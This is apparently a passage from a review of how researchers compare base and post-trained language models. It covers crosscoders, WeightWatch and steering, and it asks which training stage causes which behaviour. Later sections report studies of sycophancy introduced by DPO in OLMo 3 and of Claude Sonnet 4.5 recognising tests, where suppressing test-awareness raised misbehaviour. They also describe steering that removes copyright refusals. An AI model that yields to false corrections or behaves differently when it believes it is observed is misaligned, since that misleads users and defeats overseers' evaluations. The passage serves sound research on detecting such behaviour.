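These differences are very large. When Findeis and colleagues compared six models from different companies with GPT-4o, using other prompts, the five traits that varied most all had strengths between −0.71 and 0.71. By this measure, the two versions of Maverick differed more than many rival products do.

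The numbers depend on Gemini's labels, which the researchers checked only in part. One researcher labeled 100 pairs for ten traits, and when both the human and Gemini labels marked a difference, they matched about 86% of the time on average. The ten traits included verbosity but not the other four traits in the table. The project's web app, Feedback Forensics, has since added a second human labeler. Still, the overall results are probably right, because emojis and enthusiasm are easy to recognize and users had already complained about them.

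From these results, an outsider could reasonably guess that Meta had tuned the arena version to please human judges, and LMArena's statement supports that guess. It's much harder to work out whose preferences Meta used. LMArena's voters favored wordier and more enthusiastic answers only slightly (a kappa of 0.16 means 58% of the time), and they were nearly indifferent to engagement and pronouns. MultiPref's annotators favored all five traits. The model therefore matches MultiPref better than it matches votes from LMArena, where it competed, but Meta might have used either or neither. The comparison also can't show whether Meta used RL, fine-tuned the model on chatty examples, or derived one version from the other.

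### A Gemma model with known preference training

Google released the chat model Gemma-2-9b-it, and other researchers trained it further with SimPO and released the result. SimPO learns from ranked pairs of answers, as DPO does, but needs no reference model. In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Boughorbel, Dalvi and colleagues used crosscoders to look for what SimPO had changed. Since they knew the training method, they could ask whether the changes fit its purpose.

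The paper first compares the two chat models directly, as an outsider with both checkpoints would. The crosscoder had no latents exclusive to either model. The paper suggests that SimPO mostly adjusts surface preferences in a model that has already learned to follow instructions, without adding new internal concepts.

They then compared each chat model with the original base model. After checking for false exclusives with latent scaling, they found 113 latents specific to Gemma-2-9b-it and 92 specific to the SimPO version. A language model sorted these into 31 categories in seven classes, and the researchers compared each class's share of the total. They report large changes, but the shares correspond to small counts. The last column below gives the whole numbers that fit the published percentages, assuming that the researchers categorized 112 and 89 latents:

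| Class | Share before SimPO | Share after | Reported change | Implied count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic capabilities | 6.25% | 8.99% | +43.8% | 7 to 8 |
| Safety and content moderation | 16.07% | 21.35% | +32.8% | 18 to 19 |
| Information processing | 16.96% | 17.98% | +6.0% | 19 to 16 |
| Specialized capabilities, such as code and mathematics | 28.57% | 23.60% | −17.4% | 32 to 21 |
| Error handling and quality control | 6.25% | 4.49% | −28.1% | 7 to 4 |

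The 32.8% rise in safety therefore comes from one extra latent and a smaller total. The largest changes are in single categories. Instruction following rose by 151.7%, which fits a doubling in the number of latents, perhaps from one to two. Hallucination management fell by 68.5% and the model's references to itself fell by 44.1%, which fit drops from four latents to one and from nine to four. Retraining the crosscoder could easily change counts this small, and the paper doesn't report doing so.

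Boughorbel and colleagues argue that the pattern fits preference optimization. People who rank answers tend to reward safe, polished responses that follow instructions, and a model trained on their rankings may become more confident and check itself less. This is plausible, but a similar argument could have explained many other patterns. SimPO makes a model favor whatever kinds of answers were ranked higher, so knowing the method doesn't tell you which traits should rise.

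The models' LMArena scores only weakly support the latent comparison. With corrections for style, the SimPO version scored 19 points higher overall and 30 points higher in Chinese, which fits the extra linguistic latent. But its instruction-following score rose by only 14 points, less than the overall gain, even though that category had grown most among the latents. The researchers say the arena scores reflect the decline in code and mathematics latents, but the coding and mathematics scores each rose by 11 points, the smallest gains among the listed categories.

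### Image prompts, marketing and equations

The SimPO study looked for the effects of a method its researchers already knew. Zhong and Raghunathan used WeightWatch to look for training topics in OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B without assuming what those topics were. They ran each chat model on a million public conversations and kept the ones whose activations aligned most or least with the main directions of that model's weight difference. This left roughly 5,000 conversations each for OLMo and Llama and 4,500 for Qwen. They grouped the conversations by meaning, had a language model summarize each group, and checked the noisy groups with keyword searches.

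Zhong and Raghunathan report that OLMo's conversations, and to a lesser extent Qwen's, often asked for prompts to give to Midjourney, a service that generates images from text. Marketing strategy stood out for OLMo and Llama, equation solving for Llama, and Chinese political ideology for Qwen. They describe these as previously undocumented priorities in fine-tuning.

Their appendix also has a useful comparison, the same keyword counts for their three test models that developers had trained to forget something. Here are the numbers of conversations containing each keyword:

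| Keyword | OLMo | Qwen | Llama | The three "forgetting" models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midjourney | 83 | 47 | 27 | 0, 8, 6 |
| Marketing | 81 | 39 | 84 | 85, 91, 73 |
| Equation | 24 | 22 | 57 | 27, 18, 34 |
| Socialism (in Chinese) | 11 | 15 | 10 | 7, 2, 9 |

The researchers caution against comparing these counts exactly, because they ran the three forgetting models on fewer conversations, but the marketing result still looks doubtful. Nobody was trying to teach those three models marketing or make them forget it, yet the word came up about as often for them as for OLMo and Llama. The simplest explanation is that people often ask chatbots about marketing. The Midjourney result is much more convincing, and the equations result is fairly convincing.

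OLMo's developers publish their training data, so Zhong and Raghunathan could check their findings against it. OLMo's fine-tuning data included Tulu v2, part of which came from ShareGPT, a set of ChatGPT conversations. "Midjourney" appeared in 337 of Tulu's examples and "marketing" in 9,237. The fine-tuning data therefore covered both subjects.

But this check is easy to pass, because a collection of more than 300,000 examples contains something about most subjects. Retraining OLMo without the Midjourney examples would better test whether they caused the signal. The check also shows that a subject's prominence in WeightWatch's results is a poor guide to its share of the training data. Midjourney appeared in about 0.1% of the Tulu examples but in 1.6% of OLMo's flagged conversations. "Equation" appeared in nearly 12 times as many Tulu examples as "Midjourney", yet equations stood out for Llama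 and not for OLMo.

The evidence is weaker for Qwen and Llama, whose fine-tuning data isn't public. Zhong and Raghunathan suggest that Qwen's developers used data similar to OLMo's, since Qwen also responded to image prompts. They also note that Qwen's technical report mentions giving less weight to e-commerce content, which might explain the lower count for marketing. But if the developers made that change in pretraining, the base model would share its effect, and subtracting the base model's weights should have removed it.

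Only 43% of Qwen's flagged conversations were in English, compared with 59% for OLMo and 63% for Llama. This matches Qwen's technical report, which describes a technique for transferring skills between languages during instruction tuning.

### Chinese political content

WeightWatch's evidence for Chinese ideology in Qwen is very weak. The Chinese word for socialism appeared in 15 of Qwen's flagged conversations, 11 of OLMo's and 10 of Llama's. If the word were equally common for Qwen and Llama, a split at least as uneven as 15 to 10 would occur about 42% of the time. Qwen also had more flagged conversations in Chinese (901 to Llama's 627), and the word appeared in about the same share of them, 1.7% for Qwen and 1.6% for Llama. The Chinese term for the Party Central Committee appeared five times for Qwen and once each for OLMo and Llama, which is also weak evidence.

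Jiralerspong and Bricken found much stronger evidence in a newer model, Qwen3-8B, by comparing it with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Their crosscoder reserved about 6,550 latents for each model, and one of Qwen's was most active on text about Chinese dissidents and human rights. Qwen normally refused to answer when asked about the Tiananmen Square crackdown. When they subtracted the latent's direction from its activations, Qwen described the protests and the military response. When they added the direction, Qwen defended the government's actions as a way to maintain social stability.

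To measure the effect, they wrote 30 questions on sensitive subjects such as Tibet, Xinjiang and press freedom, and had Claude Opus 4.1 rate how closely each answer followed the Chinese government's positions. Adding the direction raised Qwen's ratings and subtracting it lowered them, while the answers stayed coherent. A similar intervention had almost no effect on Llama. The researchers also found narrower latents for Taiwan, Hong Kong and Chinese lending to poorer countries. Adding one of these latents could make Qwen bring up its subject when asked only what was on its mind.

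Qwen shows this behavior without any steering. When asked about democracy in Hong Kong, the unmodified model called the city "an inalienable part of China" and praised Beijing's policy. Jiralerspong and Bricken had also expected political latents because of earlier research on topics that language models avoid. Their new finding was an internal direction that controls the behavior.

The broad latent, which appeared with all three random seeds, also appeared in two runs with fewer reserved latents and one with an ordinary crosscoder. But these matches seem to be based on similar labels, and the labels varied. In one run, the label referred to authoritarian governments and censorship in general, with an emphasis on communist regimes.

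A second comparison found a similar latent in DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. DeepSeek built that model on Qwen3-8B, so this isn't an independent replication.

### American exceptionalism and copyright refusals

In Llama, Jiralerspong and Bricken found a latent for American exceptionalism, the belief that the United States is uniquely great. Adding the latent's direction turned balanced answers about the country into claims of superiority. When they added enough of it, Llama praised the United States when asked to describe Italy. On another 30 questions, ratings of American exceptionalism in Llama's answers rose steadily as they added more, while Qwen's stayed at the lowest possible level.

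This is weaker evidence about Llama's ordinary behavior than the Chinese political latent is about Qwen's. Llama's unsteered answers were balanced, and subtracting the direction had no clear effect. The experiment shows only that Llama can produce boastful answers when steered toward them. The Llama latent was also a little less repeatable, appearing in four of the five runs with reserved latents but not in the ordinary crosscoder.

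The copyright result came from a comparison between GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, and the DeepSeek model. One latent in GPT-OSS was active when a model declined to reproduce song lyrics and other protected works. When the researchers subtracted this latent's direction, GPT-OSS tried to write lyrics it normally refuses to give. Adding the direction made the model refuse even to explain how to make a peanut butter and jelly sandwich, citing copyright. The researchers tested 30 requests for protected works and 30 harmless questions. The same kind of steering barely affected the DeepSeek model.

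The latent controls whether the model refuses, not whether it can recall memorized text. With refusals suppressed, GPT-OSS usually made up the text, including some supposed Taylor Swift lyrics, and its answers became much less coherent. Unlike the political latents, this one surprised the researchers, so it is the best example here of an open-ended search finding something nobody had asked about. They report repeated runs only for the Llama and Qwen comparison, so it is unknown how reliably this latent would reappear in another run.

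All these latents got the top exclusivity score, meaning that a linear map between the two models couldn't transfer their effects. But a random sample of top-scoring latents included ones for hiking trails, leap years and a web programming framework, so the score alone is weak evidence of an important difference. Claude also flagged 251 of Qwen's reserved latents and 351 of Llama's as possibly important. Most concerned general subjects such as violence, sexual content and hacking, often with near-duplicates in the other model. Both models refuse requests about these subjects in much the same way, so the researchers suspect that the models implement the same behavior through different internal mechanisms.

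### Pretraining or post-training?

A comparison between Qwen and Llama can't show when Qwen acquired its political behavior. The two models differ in pretraining data, architecture, tokenizer and post-training, and the crosscoder captures only the combined effect of these differences.

Suppose you score two chat models, A and B, on how often they repeat a government's positions. The gap between their scores has two parts:

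$$A_{\mathrm{post}}-B_{\mathrm{post}}=(A_{\mathrm{base}}-B_{\mathrm{base}})+\big[(A_{\mathrm{post}}-A_{\mathrm{base}})-(B_{\mathrm{post}}-B_{\mathrm{base}})\big].$$

The first part existed before post-training, and the part in square brackets arose during it. Here are two invented histories that lead to the same chat models:

| | A, base | B, base | A, chat | B, chat | Gap before post-training | Gap added by post-training |
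|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly pretraining | 55% | 3% | 60% | 5% | 52 points | 3 points |
| Mostly post-training | 5% | 3% | 60% | 5% | 2 points | 53 points |

Someone who compares only the chat models sees 60% and 5% in both cases. In the first, model A might have learned the positions from news articles in its pretraining text. In the second, its developer might have rewarded those positions or fine-tuned the model on examples of them. The copyright refusals look more like deliberate post-training, since ordinary web text contains few polite refusals to quote song lyrics, but that argument relies on background knowledge about the web rather than on the crosscoder.

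Steering can't show when a model learned a behavior, because a direction can control the behavior whether it came from pretraining or post-training. The similar latent in the DeepSeek model is also inconclusive, since that model could have inherited it from Qwen's pretraining, or each developer could have trained in the same behavior separately. Jiralerspong and Bricken make no claim about where any of their features came from. To find out, an outsider would have to test each model's base checkpoint on the same questions, in a format that a base model can answer.

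## Can a difference be traced to one training stage?

Testing a base checkpoint can show whether a behavior appeared before or during post-training. But post-training usually has several stages, and comparing the first and last checkpoints shows only the combined effect of those stages. To find out which stage caused a change, an outsider generally needs the checkpoints in between. Even those may not show why the behavior changed.

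### What the endpoints add up to

Suppose a developer runs two stages of RL on a base model $\pi_0$. Each stage reaches its optimum, and each has a KL penalty that holds the model near the checkpoint where that stage began. The formula for a single stage then applies twice:

$$\pi_1=\frac{1}{Z_1}\,\pi_0\,e^{r_1/\beta_1},\qquad \pi_2=\frac{1}{Z_2}\,\pi_1\,e^{r_2/\beta_2}.$$

Substituting the first equation into the second and taking logarithms gives

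$$\log\frac{\pi_2(y|x)}{\pi_0(y|x)}=\frac{r_1(x,y)}{\beta_1}+\frac{r_2(x,y)}{\beta_2}-\log Z_1(x)-\log Z_2(x).$$

The last two terms depend only on the prompt. The total log-ratio is therefore the sum of the rewards, each divided by its own $\beta$, plus a constant for each prompt.

Suppose the first stage gives flattering responses a reward of 1, the second gives them −1, and all other responses get 0 in both. If both values of $\beta$ are 1 and the base model flatters 20% of the time, the rate rises to about 40% after the first stage and returns to 20% after the second. The final model then gives each response the same probability as the base model does. The two models' weights could still differ, but no one could tell from their log-ratios or behavior that the developer had rewarded flattery and then penalized it.

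The balance depends on the penalty strength $\beta$ as well as the rewards. If $\beta$ were 0.1 in the first stage and 1 in the second, the same rewards, each divided by its stage's $\beta$, would add up to 10 − 1 = 9. The final model would then flatter almost every time, even though the developer trained against flattery in the last stage.

An outsider who also has $\pi_1$ can compute a separate log-ratio for each stage. These add up to the total however the model was trained, but they reveal rewards only if the ideal assumptions hold. If the second stage's penalty is measured against the original base model instead of $\pi_1$, the optimum is $\pi_0e^{r_2/\beta_2}/Z$, so the optimal probabilities don't depend on the first stage. Some stages have no penalty, as Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) report in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* for the final RL stage of OLMo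 3, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI.

### A narrow stage at the end

An outsider can sometimes detect a late training stage by comparing only the first and last checkpoints. In most of the tests in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder and colleagues compared a chat model with a copy they had fine-tuned on one subject. For five sets of false facts in a Qwen model and a Llama model, they also ran the Activation Difference Lens on the fine-tuned copy and the base model, so the difference included all of the chat training too.

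The trace was fainter, but the auditing agent still identified the subjects, and its grades did not drop significantly. With so few models, the comparison could have missed a modest drop. The result makes sense because chat training alone had left almost nothing that the lens could detect, so there was little to obscure the words about cakes.

A small late stage can therefore be detected alongside a much larger change if it is narrow enough. A broad early stage would probably be missed whether or not more training followed. The lens also doesn't show when a change was made, so an outsider who saw words about baking couldn't tell whether the baking documents came last.

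Minder and colleagues always put the narrow training last, so their test doesn't separate the effect of the training's timing from the effect of its narrowness. The trace of a narrow stage might fade if months of broad training followed it, much as it faded when they mixed ordinary text into the fine-tuning data.

### Layers are not stages

Another idea is to look at where in the network a change appears. *Same Targets, Different Computation* (Zhou, 2026) shows why a change in the late layers can't be interpreted on its own.

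Zhou cuts the base and post-trained models at the same layer, about 60% of the way through, and combines the early layers $U$ of either model with the late layers $L$ of either. The test takes place at the first token where the two models' top choices differ. If the post-trained model prefers $t^+$ and the base model $t^-$, the score of a combination is

$$Y(U,L)=\ell^{\,t^+}_{U,L}-\ell^{\,t^-}_{U,L}.$$

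The effect of swapping in the post-trained late layers can then be measured twice, once after each model's early layers:

$$\Delta_{\mathrm{base}}=Y(U_{\mathrm{base}},L_{\mathrm{post}})-Y(U_{\mathrm{base}},L_{\mathrm{base}}),$$
$$\Delta_{\mathrm{post}}=Y(U_{\mathrm{post}},L_{\mathrm{post}})-Y(U_{\mathrm{post}},L_{\mathrm{base}}).$$

The interaction is $\Delta_{\mathrm{post}}-\Delta_{\mathrm{base}}$. If it is near zero, the new late layers work equally well with either set of early layers. If it is positive, they work better with the early layers that were trained alongside them.

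| Models | $\Delta_{\mathrm{base}}$ | $\Delta_{\mathrm{post}}$ | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of five base and instruction-tuned pairs | +0.76 | +2.44 | +1.68 |
| Llama 3.1 8B and OpenMath2, on math prompts | +3.43 | +3.28 | −0.15 |

The five pairs came from the Llama, Qwen3, Qwen2.5, Mistral and OLMo 2 families, and the interaction was positive in all of them. On average, about two-thirds of the late layers' effect depended on the early layers. OpenMath2, a version of Llama fine-tuned on mathematics, was an exception. Its late layers had a larger effect than those of the instruction-tuned models, but they worked about as well after the base model's early layers as after its own.

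This difference may not come from mathematics versus instruction training, because the models differ in many other ways. Zhou therefore ran a controlled experiment, training two versions of a model on identical answers in four formats. One version learned to produce each format when asked in ordinary words, the other when given an invented code such as "DAX". Both followed the requests almost perfectly. The interaction was higher with the codes, by 5.56 for Qwen3 4B and 4.18 for Llama 3.1 8B. Training on the same answers can thus change the network in different ways, and an outsider can't infer the answers from the pattern across layers.

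Zhou also measured the interaction at the published stages of Tulu 3, a Llama-based model. It was 0.46 after SFT, 1.73 after DPO and 2.20 after the final RL stage. Zhou warns against treating the increases as the effects of the individual stages. Each number compares one checkpoint with the base model at the tokens where those two first disagree, so each stage is measured on a different set of tokens.

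A change in a model's answers can also come from the network's early layers. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked models whether German texts were written by a person or an AI. Simple classifiers trained on the models' activations separated the texts well, but the models' own answers were poor, and post-training made them worse on average. In two models with published checkpoints from different training stages, the change came during SFT. Swapping layers between checkpoints traced it to weights in the early layers.

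Laubrock then added 2,000 correctly labeled judgments of news texts to a model's fine-tuning data. The model's answers improved on newspaper and textbook passages but became inverted on chat messages. Someone who tested that model only on chats might conclude that its developer had used the wrong labels.

### Comparing one stage with the next

Karouzos and colleagues traced how varied a model's answers were across the published checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B. They collected 16 answers to each prompt in 15 tasks, converted the answers to vectors that represent their meaning, and averaged the distances between them. OLMo 3 comes in a Think version, which reasons before answering, and an Instruct version, which answers directly. The table gives each stage's effect as a percentage of the base model's diversity:

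| Version | SFT | DPO | RL | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |

The two versions ended up with similar diversity, but different stages were responsible. An outsider who saw only the endpoints might have assumed it was the same stage in both. The names of the methods wouldn't have helped, since both versions went through SFT, DPO and RL. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference to the data. The Think version learned from the reasoning of two other models, while the Instruct version's examples came from more varied sources.

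The table also omits a step. The Instruct version's SFT started from the Think version's SFT checkpoint, not from the base model, so the −38 combines −62 from the Think SFT and +24 from the Instruct SFT. The Instruct SFT made answers more varied, though comparing its checkpoint with the base model suggests it made them less varied.

Several other studies find the largest change at SFT. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026), which tested every checkpoint the same way, reports that OLMo 2 7B's recall failures fell from 194 in 400 tests to 58 after SFT, then to 49 after DPO and 48 after RL. The main comparison in *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) switches from plain text to a chat template at SFT, so it can't separate the effect of SFT from that of the format. The study does repeat some measurements with plain text throughout.

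The choice of measure can even reverse a stage's apparent effect. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) reports that RL improved a Tulu model's results on competition mathematics when the model had 16 attempts at each problem, but the checkpoint from before RL did better with 256 attempts. RL seems to have made correct answers more reliable while losing some variety.

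Later stages can also change behaviors learned in earlier ones. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) tracked unintended behaviors that Tulu 3 had learned from its SFT data. DPO and RL strengthened some and weakened others, in no pattern the researchers could predict, but generally didn't remove them. The strength of a behavior in the final model is therefore weak evidence of which stage introduced it.

Even with every checkpoint, it's hard to say what a stage would have done on its own. *Olmo 3* (2025) found that RL gave better results starting from the DPO checkpoint than from the SFT checkpoint. DPO might have made RL more effective, or its own benefits might have carried over. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) addresses this problem by training models through five sequences of stages, including DPO before RL and RL before DPO. A released model has been through only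 one sequence, so an outsider can't make that comparison without retraining the model.

Different kinds of training might leave recognizably different traces. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) compared one base model with an SFT-trained version and an RL-trained version, using a separate crosscoder for each. Most latents were shared with the base model, but the model-specific ones were distributed very differently after SFT than after RL. Both versions started from the base model, though, so this doesn't show that an outsider could separate the two traces when one stage follows the other.

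### From the right stage to the cause

The best case study that traces a behavior to its source is about sycophancy in OLMo 3. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) asked models factual questions, objected to their correct answers, and counted how often the models switched to a wrong one. OLMo 3 7B switched 12% of the time after SFT and 32% after DPO, and the rate stayed about the same through RL.

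An outsider with the checkpoints could have found all of this. The preference data contained no obvious examples that rewarded agreeing with users, though the outsider might reasonably have guessed otherwise. Only 4% of the data was conversations with more than one turn, and in the 11 examples where a user corrected a fact, the model didn't give in to a false correction.

The cause was in how the developers had made the pairs. In about half of them, Qwen3-32B had written the preferred response and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B the rejected one. The larger model gives in to objections 22.5 times as often. Blank and colleagues point out that the reward that best explains such labels is

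$$\log\frac{p_{\mathrm{preferred}}(y)}{p_{\mathrm{rejected}}(y)},$$

where the two probabilities are those the larger and smaller models give to the response. In effect, DPO rewarded OLMo for resembling the larger model and not the smaller one, and this included the larger model's tendency to give in.

They tested this explanation by retraining. Training on only the Qwen pairs produced a sycophancy rate of 35%, which fell to 0.6% when the preferences in those pairs were reversed. Across 15 pairs of teacher models, the log ratio of the teachers' sycophancy rates accounted for 76% of the variation in the trained models. SFT on the preferred responses raised sycophancy less than half as much as DPO did, so the contrast between the two teachers mattered.

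Tulu 3 also went through DPO, but its sycophancy fell slightly at that stage. When Blank and colleagues replaced its preference pairs with ones written by the two Qwen models, sycophancy more than doubled. So it would be wrong to attribute sycophancy to DPO in general or to a deliberate reward for agreement. Comparing the checkpoints identified the stage, but finding the cause required OLMo's public training data and many new training runs.

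### What a developer can track

A developer has snapshots from within each stage and can choose test prompts with the training in mind. Anthropic used this advantage to study why Claude Sonnet 4.5 said more often, as training went on, that it was being tested.

Anthropic trained a sparse autoencoder on one post-training snapshot and checked that it also reconstructed other snapshots' activations well. It then compared an early post-training snapshot with the final model on several sets of prompts and ranked the latents by how much their average activation had risen. In scenarios designed to tempt the model to misbehave, latents for "fake or suspicious content" and similar ideas were among the ten that rose most. For one set, Anthropic measured activations only on the prompts, so the model's remarks about being tested couldn't explain the increase.

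How much the activations changed depended heavily on the prompts. They barely changed on pretraining documents but changed a lot on random chat questions, mostly in latents for the chat format.

Anthropic then tested whether these representations affected behavior. On 100 tempting scenarios, the unmodified model said more than 80% of the time that it was being tested, and it never misbehaved. Suppressing some of the directions related to testing raised misbehavior to as much as 8% or 9%, while suppressing ten random latents caused none. Suppression had a larger effect on the earlier snapshot, which Anthropic takes as a sign that later training had also improved the model's behavior in ways that didn't depend on recognizing tests.

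This is stronger evidence than a list of changed latents, but the comparison covers everything that changed between two snapshots and doesn't identify a specific reward. The tempting scenarios closely resembled ones Anthropic had used in training, so that training may be the source. To confirm this, Anthropic would need to compare snapshots from before and after that training, or retrain the model without it. Anthropic reports that the internal representations of the later Claude Sonnet 5 seem to largely distinguish tests from real use, with only modest effects on behavior so far.

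Researchers outside the company can do something similar with open models. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) looked for a direction that separates test prompts from ordinary chats at each stage of OLMo 3. The base models already had one. It separated the prompts better after SFT and then hardly changed, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.998 between the directions found after SFT, DPO and RL.

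The effect of steering with the direction, by contrast, grew at every stage. So did the share of answers in which the 32-billion-parameter model showed signs of knowing it was being tested, which rose from 0.9% in the base model to 3.4% after SFT, 3.8% after DPO and 6.1% after RL. Whether awareness of testing "came from" pretraining, SFT or RL therefore depends on whether you mean the representation, the effect of steering with it, or the model's remarks about being tested.

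### Missing and misleading base models

All these comparisons need the right starting checkpoint, which isn't always obvious. *Coopshift* (2026), which compares 21 checkpoints from seven model families, notes that InternLM2 has two releases that could be mistaken for its base model. The SFT model was trained from one of them, and the other had extra pretraining. An outsider who subtracted the wrong one would conclude that post-training had removed what the extra pretraining added.

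Even the right base model may have learned some assistant behavior before post-training. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) notes that recent base models such as Llama and Mistral may have trained on text from other language models, and treats OpenAI's older davinci-002 as a cleaner example. Suppose chatbot transcripts in the pretraining data raised a model's rate of flattery from 5% to 25%, and post-training raised it to 30%. Comparing the two checkpoints would show the 5-point increase from post-training but miss the 20-point increase from the transcripts.

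Test questions can leak into pretraining as well. *DCR* (2025) found signs that Qwen2.5 models had been trained on much of the content of some public benchmarks, so those benchmarks are risky to use in a contrast set.

When the developer hasn't released the starting checkpoint, you can sometimes reconstruct it from several models fine-tuned from it. *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models* (Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen, 2024) does this for models fine-tuned with low-rank adapters. As a simplified example, suppose three fine-tuned models have the weights (5, 7, 2), (4, 9, 2) and (4, 7, 1), and you know each differs from the original in only one number. The original must be (4, 7, 2). Averaging the models would instead give about (4.3, 7.7, 1.7).

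Low-rank adapters can change every number in a matrix, but only along a few directions, and that restriction plays the same role. The method works as follows:

1. Average the fine-tuned models' weights as a first guess at the original.
2. Subtract the guess from each model and keep only the strongest directions of the difference, as an estimate of that model's fine-tuning.
3. Subtract each estimate from its model and average the results to get a better guess.
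4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the guess stops changing.

Horwitz and colleagues recovered the original weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion almost exactly from five adapted models. For Mistral 7B, they used 12 models trained with SFT or 8 trained with DPO. Their method doesn't cover recovery after full fine-tuning, which they describe as probably the hardest case.

The method also recovers only the model that the fine-tuned versions were directly made from. If hobbyists have fine-tuned a released chat model, combining their versions recovers that chat model, which is already public. To recover an unpublished base model, an outsider would need several versions that the developer had made directly from it with low-rank adapters. In 2024, Horwitz and colleagues knew of no major model family released that way.
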